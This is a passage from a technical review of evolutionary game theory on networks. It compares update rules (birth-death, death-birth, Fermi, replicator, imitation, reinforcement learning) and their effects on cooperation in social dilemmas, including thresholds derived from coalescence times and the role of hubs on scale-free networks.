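
### Why the order of birth and death matters

Under both birth-death and death-birth updating, reproduction depends on fitness and death is random. The two rules differ only in which comes first, and this order decides which strategy wins. When cooperators are rare in the same example, a cooperator with a defecting neighbour has, on average, one cooperator among its other three neighbours, so it earns 5 − 4 = 1. Nowak and colleagues picture such a player as the tip of a row of cooperators. The defector next to the tip has one cooperating neighbour and earns 5. A defector on the far side of that one has no cooperating neighbours and earns 0.

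Under birth-death updating, the tip competes with the defector beside it, since each can replace the other with a copy of itself. The tip earns 1 and the defector 5, so the defector reproduces more often. The same comparison determines who copies whom under the Fermi rule. The defector gets as much help from the tip as the tip gets from the cooperator behind it, so the tip is worse off by the cost of cooperating with four neighbours.

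Under death-birth updating, a player that dies does not compete for its own place. If the defector beside the tip dies, the tip competes with the defector's other neighbours, which earn 0, so cooperation has an advantage of 1. If the tip dies, the cooperator behind it earns 6 on average and competes with defectors that earn 5, so the advantage is again 1.

These differences do not depend on how common cooperators are. Between direct neighbours, a cooperator is on average behind by kc. Between two neighbours of the same player, it is ahead by b − kc, which gives the threshold b/c > k directly. Under the Moran rule, both kinds of contest occur, because the player competes with its neighbours to keep its own strategy. The contests between neighbours carry a weight of k in the total and those involving the player a weight of 2, so cooperation wins if

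k(b − kc) − 2kc > 0,

or b/c > k + 2. In the example, the sum is 4 × 1 − 2 × 4 = −4, and defection wins.

Wang, Perc and Szolnoki (2024), in *Evolutionary dynamics of any multiplayer game on regular graphs*, found the same distinction in games with any number of players and strategies. Under the Fermi rule, a strategy spreads at a rate proportional to how far its users' payoffs exceed their neighbours', whereas under death-birth updating the comparison is with players two links away.

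### Mixing the two orders

Natural populations do not follow a strict order of one birth and one death, so it would be troubling if cooperation depended on one. Zukewich, Kurella and colleagues (2013), in *Consolidating Birth-Death and Death-Birth Processes in Structured Populations*, let each step follow death-birth updating with probability δ and birth-death updating otherwise. The two kinds of contest then mix in the same proportions, and a cooperator's average advantage is

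δ(b − kc) + (1 − δ)(−kc) = δb − kc.

Selection favours cooperation if b/c > k/δ. With four neighbours (k = 4) and an equal mixture (δ = 1/2), the benefit must exceed eight times the cost. Zukewich and colleagues simulated the mixture on a square lattice, and the results agreed well with the theory despite the lattice's many loops.

Zukewich and colleagues explain the result in terms of kin selection and kin competition. Cooperators gain from living near other cooperators (kin selection), but lose if they spread only by displacing other cooperators, or if the neighbours they help displace them (kin competition). Under pure birth-death updating, the two effects cancel exactly. They therefore call this a critical point and warn that results derived from it may not hold if the model changes slightly.

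The warning against "never" is fair, since any share of death-birth steps makes cooperation possible in principle. But the b/c threshold rises without limit as δ falls towards zero. If one step in a hundred is death-birth and players have four neighbours, b/c must exceed 400, a ratio few real situations would reach. Results derived from pure birth-death updating therefore remain a good guide when nearly all steps are birth-death.

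Brewster, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Mixed updating in structured populations*, extended the mixture to networks whose players have different degrees, for strategies whose fitness does not depend on what others do. They proved that without selection the fixation probability, averaged over all starting places, is 1/N on every network and for every δ. But it can vary greatly between starting places. In a star of seven players, where one hub links to six others, a newcomer at the hub takes over with probability 1/2 under death-birth updating and 1/37 under birth-death updating. With an equal mixture the probability is 1/7, and they proved that under this mixture it is 1/N from every starting place on every network. Comparing a fixation probability with 1/N is therefore valid only if the newcomer is placed at random, except on regular networks or under the equal mixture.

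### Beyond the donation game

The altered payoffs apply to any of the four games. With R = 1, P = 0, S = 0.2 and T = 1.8, the Snowdrift game settles at 20% cooperators without a network. The table gives the prediction for a large network where each player has four neighbours.

| Rule | Altered S | Altered T | Cooperators at equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| No network | 0.20 | 1.80 | 20% |
| Birth-death, Fermi | −0.10 | 2.10 | 0% |
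| Moran | 0.36 | 1.64 | 36% |
| Death-birth | 0.54 | 1.46 | 54% |

Ohtsuki and Nowak show that death-birth and Moran updating always raise cooperation in Snowdrift games with S = 2 − T. Birth-death updating and the Fermi rule raise it if T is below 1.5 and lower it if T is above 1.5, for any degree. Hauert and Doebeli's lattice simulations showed a similar pattern, but Ohtsuki and Nowak say a quantitative comparison is difficult because those simulations did not use weak selection.

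The theory also explains the symmetry that Roca and colleagues found under the Fermi rule at β = 0.1 between Stag Hunt and Snowdrift games that mirror each other across the line S + T = 1. The Fermi rule's correction, m = (1 + S − T)/(k − 2), is the same for both games in such a pair, so it shifts the Snowdrift mixture and the Stag Hunt tipping point by equal amounts.

A network can also turn one kind of game into another. Under death-birth updating with three neighbours, a Prisoner's Dilemma with S = −0.7 and T = 1.1 has altered payoffs of S = −0.15 and T = 0.55. This makes it a Stag Hunt, in which cooperation wins if more than a quarter of the players cooperate at first. With eight neighbours the tipping point is about 94%, so the network does little to help cooperation. With three neighbours, a Prisoner's Dilemma with higher temptation and lower risk, such as S = −0.25 and T = 1.75, becomes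 a Snowdrift game in which half of the population cooperates.

Nowak and colleagues describe a more general result. Under weak selection, the network, the update rule and the population size affect which of two strategies does better only through a single number, the structure coefficient σ. In the present notation, cooperators do better if

T − S < σ.

In a large well-mixed population, σ is 1. On large regular networks where each player has k neighbours, it is still 1 under birth-death updating and the Fermi rule, but rises to (k + 3)/(k + 1) under the Moran rule and (k + 1)/(k − 1) under death-birth updating. With four neighbours, in the square of Prisoner's Dilemma payoffs that Roca and colleagues simulated, cooperators do better in 22% of games under death-birth updating, 8% under the Moran rule, and none under birth-death updating or the Fermi rule.

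Zukewich and colleagues conclude that under weak selection, population structure never inhibits cooperation in any social dilemma, including Snowdrift, if the update rule is a mixture of birth-death and death-birth steps. They compare the fixation probabilities of the two strategies, so their result does not conflict with the table above, where birth-death updating drives cooperators from 20% to extinction. In that game, defectors already have the higher fixation probability without a network, because T − S is 1.6. The network leaves defectors ahead but removes the minority of cooperators who would otherwise have persisted.

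### Exact thresholds for finite networks

The results so far assume an infinite population and ignore loops. Allen and colleagues removed both assumptions by tracing strategies backwards in time. Under random copying, a player got its strategy from a neighbour, which got it from one of its own neighbours, and so on, so the trail back through the network is a random walk. Trails that start from two players eventually meet at a common ancestor, and the expected time until they do is called the coalescence time. It equals the expected total time that the two players hold different strategies after a newcomer appears.

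Let t_n be the average coalescence time for two players at the ends of a random walk of n steps. Under death-birth updating and weak selection, cooperation in the donation game does better than random copying if

b(t₃ − t₁) − ct₂ > 0.

The condition for cooperation compares a cooperator with a player two steps away that competes with it for an empty place. The competitor pays the cost less often, by an amount that grows with t₂. It also receives the benefit less often, by an amount that grows with t₃ − t₁, because its neighbours are one or three steps from the cooperator. If t₃ exceeds t₁, the condition is b/c > t₂/(t₃ − t₁). Finding the threshold for a given network only requires solving a set of linear equations, one for each pair of players.

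On a regular network of N players, t₁ = N − 1, t₂ = N − 2 and t₃ = N + N/k − 3, so the threshold is

b/c > (N − 2)/(N/k − 2).

With four neighbours, the critical benefit-to-cost ratio is 6 for a population of 20, 4.26 for 100 and 4.002 for 10,000. If the population is no more than twice the number of neighbours, no benefit is large enough for selection to favour cooperation, because too many of a cooperator's competitors also receive its help. The extreme case is a well-mixed population, where everyone is a neighbour of everyone else.

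The formula does not contain the clustering coefficient. Under weak selection and death-birth updating, an eight-neighbour lattice, which has many triangles, therefore has the same threshold as a random regular network of the same size and degree. Triangles had a large effect, however, in the simulations of the replicator rule and unconditional imitation. Wang and colleagues point out in their 2026 review that the exact threshold does depend on clustering in public goods games, where players interact in groups, and that pair approximation misses this.

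Selection can favour cooperation without making it likely to win. If payoffs are averages over neighbours, a single cooperator's fixation probability on a regular network is approximately

1/N + (w/2N)[b(N/k − 2) − c(N − 2)].

With N = 100, k = 4, b = 5, c = 1 and w = 0.01, a single cooperator among defectors takes over with probability 1.085%, compared with 1% without selection. A single defector among cooperators takes over with probability 0.915%. If rare random changes kept reintroducing the extinct strategy, the population would cooperate about 54% of the time.

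For birth-death updating, Allen and colleagues derive a similar condition. On a regular network it reduces to −b − c(N − 1) > 0, which is impossible when the benefit b and cost c are positive. The result that birth-death updating never favors cooperation on these networks therefore does not depend on the pair approximation.

### Networks of any shape

The coalescence method works for every connected network, including those with links of different strengths. Allen and colleagues computed the death-birth threshold for 1.3 million random networks of 100 to 150 players. In 71% of them, selection could favour cooperation if the benefit was large enough. In the others, selection could instead favour spite, which means lowering one's own payoff to harm others. Cooperation became harder as the average degree rose, but networks with the same average degree could have very different thresholds.

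Strong ties between pairs of players help cooperation most. If each player in a large network has four neighbours and interacts with one of them ten times as often as with each of the others, the threshold falls from 4 to 1.64, because cooperators mostly help a partner who is likely to share their strategy. Allen, Lippner and Nowak (2019), in *Evolutionary games on isothermal graphs*, measure this with an "effective degree", the effective number of neighbours per player, for networks where every player's links have the same total strength.

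A star network cannot support cooperation in this model. A random walk on a star alternates between the hub and an outer player, so walks of one and three steps are equivalent, t₁ equals t₃, and the benefit drops out of the condition. But if a link joins the hubs of two large stars, cooperation needs only b/c > 2.5.

A network with a lower critical ratio is not always better for cooperation. The critical ratio is the point where a cooperator's fixation probability passes 1/N. *Fixation probabilities in evolutionary dynamics under weak selection* (2019) points out that this ratio is not enough to compare two networks, because above it the probability can rise faster on one than on the other. The network with the higher critical ratio may therefore give cooperators the better chance once the benefit is large.

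Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Social comparison shapes the evolution of cooperation in structured populations*, kept death-birth updating but added λ times the neighbours' average payoff to each player's fitness. A player benefits from its neighbours' success if λ is positive and suffers from it if λ is negative. On a large network without triangles where every player has k neighbours, this definition of fitness gives a threshold of (k + λ)/(1 + λ) for λ above −1. With four neighbours, the threshold is 3 for λ = 0.5 and 7 for λ = −0.5. The definition of fitness, like the order of birth and death, can therefore move the threshold by several units.

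The result that cooperation cannot evolve under birth-death updating or the Fermi rule also assumes that the game stays the same. Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Stochastic Games on Evolutionary Dynamics in Structured Populations*, cite earlier work in which cooperation could evolve under both rules on regular networks because the players' behaviour changed the game they played next. Their theory covers death-birth updating on any network. They found that such changes to the game favoured cooperation in donation games but not in public goods or Snowdrift games.

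### Where the theorems stop

Allen and colleagues checked their formula against simulations on four kinds of network with 100 players each. It was highly accurate when cooperating reduced fitness by 2.5%, the reduction measured for one cooperative behaviour in yeast. Stronger selection can instead produce a lasting mixture of cooperators and defectors. Wang and colleagues' review gives an example with death-birth updating on a lattice of 10,000 players, with S = 0 and T = 1.7. At a selection strength of 0.01, the population behaved almost as if copying were random and soon became uniform, but at 0.1 it settled into a lasting mixture. The fixation probability then has little to do with the stationary level of cooperation that a simulation of ordinary length would measure.

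Computing power is another limit. The largest population that Wang and colleagues found in the literature on coalescence times had about 5,000 players, but a laptop can simulate a lattice of 160,000 players.

A more basic restriction is that the theorems above do not cover the replicator rule. They all start from random copying and treat payoffs as a small disturbance, but under the replicator rule, players with equal payoffs never copy each other. If all payoffs shrink to a hundredth of their size, the constant Φ shrinks with them, and every copying probability stays the same. If Φ stays fixed instead, every copying probability falls to a hundredth of its value. When players revise one at a time, the same sequences of changes then occur with the same probabilities, only more slowly. Making the payoffs small therefore never produces weak selection in the sense of these proofs.

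The separation of time scales also disappears. Under the replicator rule, clusters form through the same payoff-driven copying that changes the overall level of cooperation, so r need not settle at 1/(k − 1) first. This conclusion follows from the rule's formula, not from a published theorem. The nearest published support is Ohtsuki and Nowak's remark that the intensity of selection cancels out in the ordinary replicator equation.

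Random copying cancels out in a well-mixed population, but on a network it determines how the strategies are arranged. If players copy a randomly chosen neighbour with probability 1/2, plus or minus a small amount proportional to the payoff difference, their rule is equivalent to the Fermi rule under weak selection, so the theorem that cooperation never wins the donation game on a regular network applies to it. The theorem does not apply to the replicator rule, although both rules produce the same equation in a well-mixed population.

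Unconditional imitation lies outside the theory for a similar reason, because shrinking all payoffs leaves their ranking unchanged.

Even for the Fermi rule, the result that cooperators never do better in a prisoner's dilemma holds only at weak selection. With S = 0, the condition T − S < 1 means that cooperators do better only if T is below 1. Szabó and colleagues' simulations on the square lattice agree with this at very high noise. At moderate noise, however, cooperators survived up to about T = 1.1, although the weak-selection theory predicts that defectors do better whenever T is above 1.

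## Do hubs change which rule favours cooperation?

In most of the simulations described so far, every player had the same number of neighbours, and the replicator rule supported little cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma. In 2005, Francisco Santos and Jorge Pacheco simulated the replicator rule on scale-free networks, where a few hubs have far more neighbours than everyone else. They found that cooperators dominated in both the weak Prisoner's Dilemma and Snowdrift at every temptation they tried.

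Santos, Pacheco and Lenaerts (2006), in *Evolutionary dynamics of social dilemmas in structured heterogeneous populations*, extended this work to the whole square of games. They used 10,000 players with an average of four neighbours each, started with half of them as cooperators, and ran each game 100 times on ten different networks.

Santos and colleagues built their scale-free networks with the Barabási–Albert model, which adds players one at a time and links each newcomer to existing players with a probability proportional to the number of links they already have. Early arrivals become hubs, and the hubs tend to be linked to one another. To test whether the links between hubs matter, Santos and colleagues also swapped the ends of links at random, which breaks up those ties but keeps every player's number of links the same.

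Even random networks with small differences in degree raised cooperation in all three dilemmas. On the scale-free networks with swapped links, cooperators dominated Snowdrift at every T. They also survived in Stag Hunt games with S below T − 1, where a well-mixed population that starts half cooperative ends in full defection. On the original Barabási–Albert networks, cooperators eliminated defectors in every Snowdrift game and survived larger risks in the Prisoner's Dilemma. The results held for populations of 100 to 100,000 and when players updated their strategies one at a time.

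### A cooperating hub and a defecting hub

Suppose two hubs in a weak Prisoner's Dilemma with T = 1.5 each have 40 neighbours, half of whom cooperate at first. One hub cooperates and earns 20, and the other defects and earns 30. Their neighbours are ordinary players who have four neighbours each and so can earn at most 6. For simplicity, assume that half of an ordinary player's other three neighbours always cooperate, and that ordinary players change strategy only by copying their hub.

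Under the replicator rule, an ordinary player picks its hub with probability 1/4, then copies it with probability equal to the payoff difference divided by 60. A defector beside the cooperating hub earns 3.75 on average, so it becomes a cooperator with probability 0.068 per round. A cooperator beside the defecting hub earns 1.5 and becomes a defector with probability 0.119. The defecting hub therefore spreads its strategy faster at first, but it earns nothing from a neighbour that has copied it.

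| Revisions so far | Cooperating hub: cooperating neighbours | Cooperating hub: payoff | Defecting hub: cooperating neighbours | Defecting hub: payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 30 |
| 1 | 21.4 | 21.4 | 17.6 | 26.4 |
| 3 | 24.1 | 24.1 | 14.3 | 21.5 |
| 5 | 26.8 | 26.8 | 12.1 | 18.2 |
| 10 | 32.4 | 32.4 | 8.9 | 13.3 |
| 20 | 38.2 | 38.2 | 5.9 | 8.9 |

After three revisions, the cooperating hub earns more than the defecting one. Neither hub copies its ordinary neighbours, because they all earn less. The defecting hub can still copy another hub, but this takes time. If the two hubs are neighbours, after ten revisions the defecting hub picks the cooperating one with probability 1/40 and then copies it with probability 0.32, so it switches about once in 126 rounds. Once it switches, it earns 8.9, which is still more than any ordinary neighbour can earn, so its neighbours start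 to copy cooperation.

The same sequence appears in a simulation in *Towards effective payoffs in the prisoner's dilemma game on scale-free networks* (Szolnoki, Perc and Danku, 2007). At T = 1.5, the last defecting hub became a cooperator after about 16,000 rounds. Its neighbours soon followed, and the level of cooperation jumped.

The example also shows why risk harms cooperators more than temptation does on these networks, as Santos and colleagues found. A higher T raises a defecting hub's payoff only while its neighbours keep cooperating, but a negative S lowers a cooperating hub's payoff for every defector around it. The hub in the example starts with a payoff of 20 + 20S, which is 10 at S = −0.5 but only 4 at S = −0.8, barely more than the defectors beside it earn. Consistent with this, *Emergence of Super Cooperation of Prisoner's Dilemma Games on Scale-Free Networks* reports that cooperation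 fails to emerge on Barabási–Albert networks in the full Prisoner's Dilemma, where S is below zero.

### Players who never stop cooperating

In *Dynamical Organization of Cooperation in Complex Topologies* (2007), Gómez-Gardeñes, Campillo and colleagues studied what individual players do after the overall level of cooperation has settled. They simulated the weak Prisoner's Dilemma under the replicator rule with 4,000 players and an average of four neighbours. After each population settled, they followed every player for another 10,000 rounds, and they repeated this on at least 1,000 networks. Some players always cooperated, some always defected, and the rest kept switching. Over a wide range of T, the switchers were the largest group.

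On scale-free networks, the permanent cooperators always formed a single connected core that included the hubs. On random networks without hubs, they split into several clusters as the temptation to defect, T, rose. More of them then had neighbours who kept switching strategy, and cooperation collapsed abruptly. On the scale-free networks, the core lost its outer members gradually, and the hubs were the last to leave. A permanent core still formed there in every run at T above 2, whereas on the random networks it disappeared at T = 2.

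Gómez-Gardeñes and colleagues also give a condition for the core to last. If a member has k_c cooperating neighbours, a defector next to it must have no more than k_c/T cooperating neighbours. At T = 1.5, a defector needs three cooperating neighbours to outearn a cooperator with four, but 22 to outearn a hub with 32. Few players other than hubs have as many as 22 neighbours.

### Unconditional imitation loses its lead

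Santos and colleagues used only the replicator rule and close relatives of it, in which players copy only neighbours that earned more. In their 2012 article on social networks, Roca and colleagues compared the replicator rule with unconditional imitation and best response on Barabási–Albert networks with an average of eight neighbours. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the replicator rule produced the most cooperation, the reverse of the result on lattices, but the gain was modest. Under both imitative rules, cooperation rose most in Snowdrift, where unconditional imitation did better than the replicator rule. Cooperation hardly changed in the Stag Hunt, the game in which lattices increase it most.

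Under best response, the results were close to those in a well-mixed population. Under this rule, a player on a hub may switch to defection no matter how much it earns by cooperating, and defection then spreads to its neighbours.

Roca and colleagues attribute the gain in Snowdrift to hubs, which on a scale-free network are more likely to switch from defection to cooperation than the reverse. On a network where everyone has the same degree, switches are equally likely in both directions. The mechanism also works at S = 0, as in the example above and in Santos and Pacheco's simulations, so Roca and colleagues are slightly too strict in saying that it requires a positive S, where cooperating carries no risk.

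The two hubs also suggest why the replicator rule overtakes unconditional imitation in the Prisoner's Dilemma. If the hubs are neighbours, the cooperating hub earns 20 in the first round and the defecting hub earns 30. Under unconditional imitation, the cooperating hub switches to defection at once. Under the replicator rule, it switches with probability 1/40 × 10/60, or 1 in 240, and after three revisions the defecting hub no longer earns more. Slow copying gives a cooperating hub time to benefit from its neighbours' cooperation. In the Snowdrift games that Roca and colleagues used, where S = 2 − T, the cooperating hub would earn more from the start at any T below 1.5, so fast copying would help it.

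The studies disagree about the Stag Hunt, in which Santos and colleagues found a clear gain. Density may partly explain the difference, because their networks averaged four neighbours per player instead of eight. On random regular networks under the replicator rule, the gain in the Stag Hunt also shrank as the number of neighbours grew.

### Total payoffs, averages and the cost of a link

Hubs are strong because they add up payoffs over many games. Soon after Santos and Pacheco's paper appeared, Wu, Xu and Wang repeated the weak Prisoner's Dilemma on Barabási–Albert networks but divided each player's total payoff by its number of neighbours (*Does the scale-free topology favor the emergence of cooperation?*). They tried three update rules: copying the best-earning neighbour, the replicator rule and the Fermi rule. Cooperation fell to low levels under all three as T rose, and under the replicator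 rule it had almost vanished above T = 1.4. The results were broadly the same on a random regular network where each player had four neighbours.

Wu and colleagues concluded that cooperation depends strongly on the dynamics of the game and that the scale-free structure may not be crucial. But when they went back to total payoffs under the same replicator rule, they recovered Santos and Pacheco's result. Their evidence is therefore much stronger on the effect of how players count payoffs than on the effect of how they copy each other.

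The table shows how the counting affects the first round of the example. The last column charges each player 0.5 for every game.

| Player | Total payoff | Average payoff | Total after a cost of 0.5 per game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperating hub | 20 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Defector beside it | 3.75 | 0.94 | 1.75 |
| Defecting hub | 30 | 0.75 | 10 |
| Cooperator beside it | 1.5 | 0.38 | −0.5 |

When payoffs are averaged, or when the cost is included, the cooperating hub earns less than the defectors around it, so it may copy them instead of being copied.

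Szolnoki and colleagues examined the range between totals and averages. They gave each player the payoff

αP + (1 − α)P/k,

where P is the total and k is the player's degree, so that α = 1 means totals and α = 0 means averages. Cooperators dominated at every T between 1 and 2 with totals and practically died out above T = 1.2 with averages. In between, cooperation declined steadily as α fell. Tomassini, Pestelacci and Luthi, in *Social Dilemmas and Cooperation in Complex Networks*, found the same pattern with a slightly different formula.

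The hubs, however, mostly kept cooperating until α was almost zero. Strategies flowed from players with many neighbours to players with few at every α above zero, and the direction reversed only with pure averages (α = 0). At low α, cooperators still held the hubs most of the time but often lost them temporarily to defectors, and these interruptions kept cooperation from spreading to the rest of the network.

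Masuda, in *Participation costs dismiss the advantage of heterogeneous networks in evolution of cooperation*, kept total payoffs but subtracted a cost h from every payoff in the game, as if maintaining each contact took some effort. This does not change which game people play. It would also make no difference under the replicator rule if everyone had the same degree. In general, however, adding a constant a to every payoff changes the difference between neighbours i and j by

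a(k_j − k_i),

so it helps whichever player has more neighbours if a is positive and harms that player if a is negative. Santos and colleagues describe their update rule as unaffected by such a constant, but this is true only between players with equal degree.

Masuda simulated the weak Prisoner's Dilemma with 5,000 players and an average of eight neighbours. Scale-free networks strongly supported cooperation only while h was below 0.24. At h = 0.3, they produced more cooperation than a random regular network only for T up to 1.4, and at h = 0.6 only for T up to 1.1. This advantage was gone at h = 1, and in Snowdrift it also disappeared at an h of about 1.

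When h was about 2 or more, hubs lost so much that they copied their less connected neighbours. Those neighbours kept their initial strategies for more than 300,000 rounds in some cases, so about half the population still cooperated after 5,000 rounds, whatever the temptation. Masuda treats this as a long transient and expects cooperation to fall later.

Setting the payoff for mutual defection to 0 only fixes the scale in a well-mixed population, but these findings show that the convention matters on a scale-free network. There, it means that no game in the weak Prisoner's Dilemma leaves a player worse off than not playing, which is the most favourable assumption for hubs short of giving players a positive payoff just for taking part.

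Supporters of the hub effect have answered in several ways. Santos and colleagues regard it as natural that people with more contacts interact more and accumulate the gains. Luthi, Tomassini and Pestelacci (2009), in *Evolutionary Games on Networks and Payoff Invariance Under Replicator Dynamics*, accept that total payoffs are sensitive to an added constant, but still find notable cooperation with a corrected scheme. Pacheco, Pinheiro and Santos (2009), in *Population Structure Induces a Symmetry Breaking Favoring the Emergence of Cooperation*, question whether hubs and ordinary players face the same game, because they found that unequal numbers of contacts make a Prisoner's Dilemma asymmetric when benefits can be proportional to the costs players incur.

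If an additional contact usually brings a net gain, total payoffs are a reasonable measure and hubs support cooperation. If contacts use up limited time or money, average payoffs or a cost per link are more realistic, and most of the effect disappears. Masuda's thresholds show how small this cost can be. At h = 0.24, the cost of a contact is about a quarter of the payoff from mutual cooperation.

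### Hubs combined with local clusters

Hubs help cooperation most in Snowdrift, and triangles help it most in the Stag Hunt, so a network with both might help in every dilemma. Buesser and Tomassini (2012), in *Evolution of Cooperation on Spatially Embedded Networks*, examined this possibility on networks whose players have positions in a plane. They used total payoffs, let players revise their strategies one at a time, and compared four rules: the replicator rule, the Fermi rule, copying the best neighbour, and a random version of that rule.

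One of their networks was Apollonian. To build such a network, one starts with three touching circles, fills the gap between them with a smaller circle that touches all three, and repeats this in every new gap. Each circle is a player, and players are neighbours if their circles touch. After nine steps, the network had 9,844 players, with large hubs and a clustering coefficient of 0.83. Yang, Lin and colleagues (2011), in *Topological Conditions of Scale-free Networks for Cooperation to Evolve*, had already shown that cooperation can spread through a whole Apollonian network from only three or four cooperating hubs.

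Buesser and Tomassini found more cooperation on this network than on Barabási–Albert networks in both Snowdrift and the Stag Hunt. The replicator and Fermi rules gave similar results, and the two rules based on the best neighbour produced more cooperation. Their explanation is that a player who picks one neighbour at random often misses a successful hub, while a player who looks for the best earner finds it. This ranking differs from the one Roca and colleagues found in the Prisoner's Dilemma, so which imitative rule most favours cooperation depends on more than the presence of hubs.

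Buesser and Tomassini then designed a lattice in which one player in sixteen is a hub. Each hub is linked to the 24 ordinary players around it and to the four nearest hubs, while ordinary players are linked only to hubs. Under the replicator and Fermi rules, cooperators made up on average 66% of the population in the Prisoner's Dilemma, 83% in the Stag Hunt and 100% in Snowdrift. On the ordinary eight-neighbour lattice, they had made up about 4% in the Prisoner's Dilemma under the replicator rule. The other two rules gave similar figures on the new network, probably because ordinary players have only hubs as neighbours, so they find a hub whether they search for one or pick a neighbour at random.

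Buesser and Tomassini doubt that such a network would form naturally. Its hubs depend on total payoffs, so a cost per link would probably weaken them too.

Kleineberg (2017), in *Metric clusters in evolutionary games on scale-free networks*, studied scale-free networks with many triangles, in which players can be assigned positions in an underlying space. Cooperators close together in this space protected one another from defectors, much as they do on a lattice. Under some conditions, these clusters sustained cooperation better than the hubs did, and unequal degrees even hindered cooperation.

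### The Fermi rule and the replicator rule on the same hubs

*Long-range social pressure and the evolution of cooperation in multiplex networks* (Pereda and Muller, 2026) compares two random update rules on a multiplex network, which links the same players in more than one way. People play a weak Prisoner's Dilemma with one set of neighbours while another set, which may be the same people, can watch them. The more vigilant neighbours a cooperator has, the less a defector gains by exploiting it. Earlier work on the model had used the replicator rule, so Pereda and Muller checked whether the Fermi rule, with a noise level of K = 0.1, gave the same results when only direct neighbours watched.

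The simulations used 1,000 players on scale-free and random networks, with an average of four neighbours (sparse) or 16 (dense), and varied both the temptation and the number of vigilant neighbours a player needed before becoming vigilant itself. The Fermi and replicator rules produced the same general pattern but different amounts of cooperation. Averaged over all settings, the level of cooperation differed by 0.13 on the dense scale-free network, the largest gap, and by 0.07 to 0.10 on the other three networks. On the dense scale-free network, the Fermi rule gave more cooperation at temptations up to about 1.4, and the replicator rule gave more from about 1.5. On the sparse scale-free network, the Fermi rule gave more at every temptation.

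The two hubs help explain why the Fermi rule does well here despite its mistakes. At K = 0.1, the payoff gap between a hub and an ordinary player is so large that the hub practically never copies the ordinary player by accident. An ordinary player that picks its hub almost certainly copies it, so it adopts the hub's strategy with probability 1/4 per round, compared with about 0.07 to 0.12 under the replicator rule. However, a cooperating hub is also more likely to copy a defecting hub with a higher payoff, with probability 1/40 instead of 1/240 in the first round. This may be why the replicator rule did better at high temptation on the dense network.

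On that network, runs also ended very differently. Where the results varied most, 57.5% of 200 runs ended with more than 80% cooperators and 41.5% with fewer than 20%. Runs that started with cooperating hubs usually reached high cooperation, while cooperation collapsed in those that started with defecting hubs. This agrees with *From Local to Global Dilemmas in Social Networks* (Pinheiro, Pacheco and Santos, 2012), which found that networks with unequal degrees turn a Prisoner's Dilemma into something like a Stag Hunt for the population as a whole, so the outcome depends on the starting conditions.

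Pereda and Muller used the Fermi rule for the rest of their study because the two rules gave qualitatively similar results. That is reasonable for asking whether vigilance helps cooperation, but the rules can give very different results at a given temptation. On the dense random network, cooperation differed by up to about 0.86 at a single setting because it collapsed at slightly different temptations under the two rules.

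## What happens when players ignore their neighbours' payoffs?

Clusters and hubs support cooperation by letting some cooperators earn a lot, which leads their neighbours to copy them. When players ignore their neighbours' payoffs, cooperation cannot spread this way, and most network effects in the Prisoner's Dilemma disappear.

### Rules that need no knowledge of others' earnings

A player using best response has to know what its neighbours did, but not what they earned. Under the voter model, a player copies a random neighbour regardless of payoffs.

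In reinforcement learning, players look only at their own payoffs. In the version that Cimini and Sánchez use, each player cooperates with some probability and has an aspiration level A, the payoff per game that it finds satisfactory. After a round in which a player with k neighbours earns a total of π, it calculates a stimulus

s = (π/k − A)/M,

where M is the largest gap between A and any of the four payoffs in the game, so s lies between −1 and 1. If q was the probability of the action the player took, the new probability is

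q + λs(1 − q) if s is positive, or q + λsq if s is negative.

The learning rate λ lies between 0 and 1. Suppose that T = 1.5, S = −0.5, A = 0.5 and λ = 0.01, and that half of a player's neighbours cooperate. If the player defected, it earned 0.75 per game, and its probability of defecting rises from, say, 60% to 60.1%. If it cooperated, it earned 0.25, and its probability of cooperating falls from, say, 40% to 39.9%.

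A simpler rule, known as aspiration dynamics, has players who always cooperate or always defect until they become dissatisfied. A player switches to the other strategy with probability

1/(1 + exp[−β(A − π)]),

which is the Fermi rule with the player's own aspiration in place of a neighbour's payoff. When selection is weak, a short calculation shows why the network hardly matters. At β = 0, every revising player flips a coin, so its strategy says nothing about its neighbours' strategies. On any network, a cooperator then earns k(1 + S)/2 on average and a defector kT/2. For small β, the fraction of cooperators settles at approximately

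1/2 + βk(1 + S − T)/16.

With k = 4, β = 0.1, T = 1.5 and S = −0.5, cooperators make up 47.5% of the population. They are in the majority only if T − S < 1, the same condition as in a large well-mixed population. The condition is easier to meet under death-birth updating because random copying makes neighbours alike, but players here don't copy each other.

### Seven rules on six kinds of population

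Cimini and Sánchez tested whether this holds more widely by running seven update rules on the same populations. Their players had mixed strategies, with initial probabilities of cooperating drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, so about half cooperated at first. They played the Prisoner's Dilemma and revised their strategies every ten rounds, or every round under reinforcement learning. Players who imitated a neighbour copied its probability of cooperating rather than its last action.

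Four of the six populations were artificial, with 1,000 players and an average of ten neighbours: a random network, a scale-free network, a lattice, and a random network whose links changed after every round, which served as the well-mixed case. The other two were real networks, one of 1,133 people at a Spanish university who exchanged e-mails and one of 10,679 users of the encryption program PGP.

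Cimini and Sánchez report results for T = 1.5 with two values of S. The table gives the stationary level of cooperation where they state it, and otherwise describes the outcome.

| Rule | S = −0.5 | S = 0 | Does the network matter? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replicator, and Fermi with β = 0.5 | mostly full defection; a little cooperation where degrees are very unequal | above 0.5 on scale-free networks; some cooperation on random networks and lattices | yes |
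| Moran, and unconditional imitation | cooperation on every fixed network, none when well mixed | cooperation on every fixed network, none when well mixed | yes |
| Voter model | 0.5 on average | 0.5 on average | no |
| Best response | 0 | above 0, falling slowly | no, but higher in larger populations |
| Reinforcement learning, A = 0.5 | 0.3 to 0.4 | 0.3 to 0.4 | no |
| Reinforcement learning, A = 1.25 | about 0.5 | about 0.5 | no |

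Under the voter model, the figure of 0.5 is an average over runs with very different outcomes. One probability of cooperating usually takes over the population, and chance determines which one, so the average over many runs equals the average at the start. Cimini and Sánchez averaged over only ten runs. If each run ends with a single probability drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, the average of ten runs has a standard error of about 0.09, so a small network effect would not show up in these simulations.

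Under best response, players could change their probability of cooperating by only 0.01 at a time, because full best response would lead to defection at once. Every population still ended in full defection when S = −0.5. When S = 0, cooperating and defecting give the same payoff against a defector, so the incentive to defect weakens as cooperation declines.

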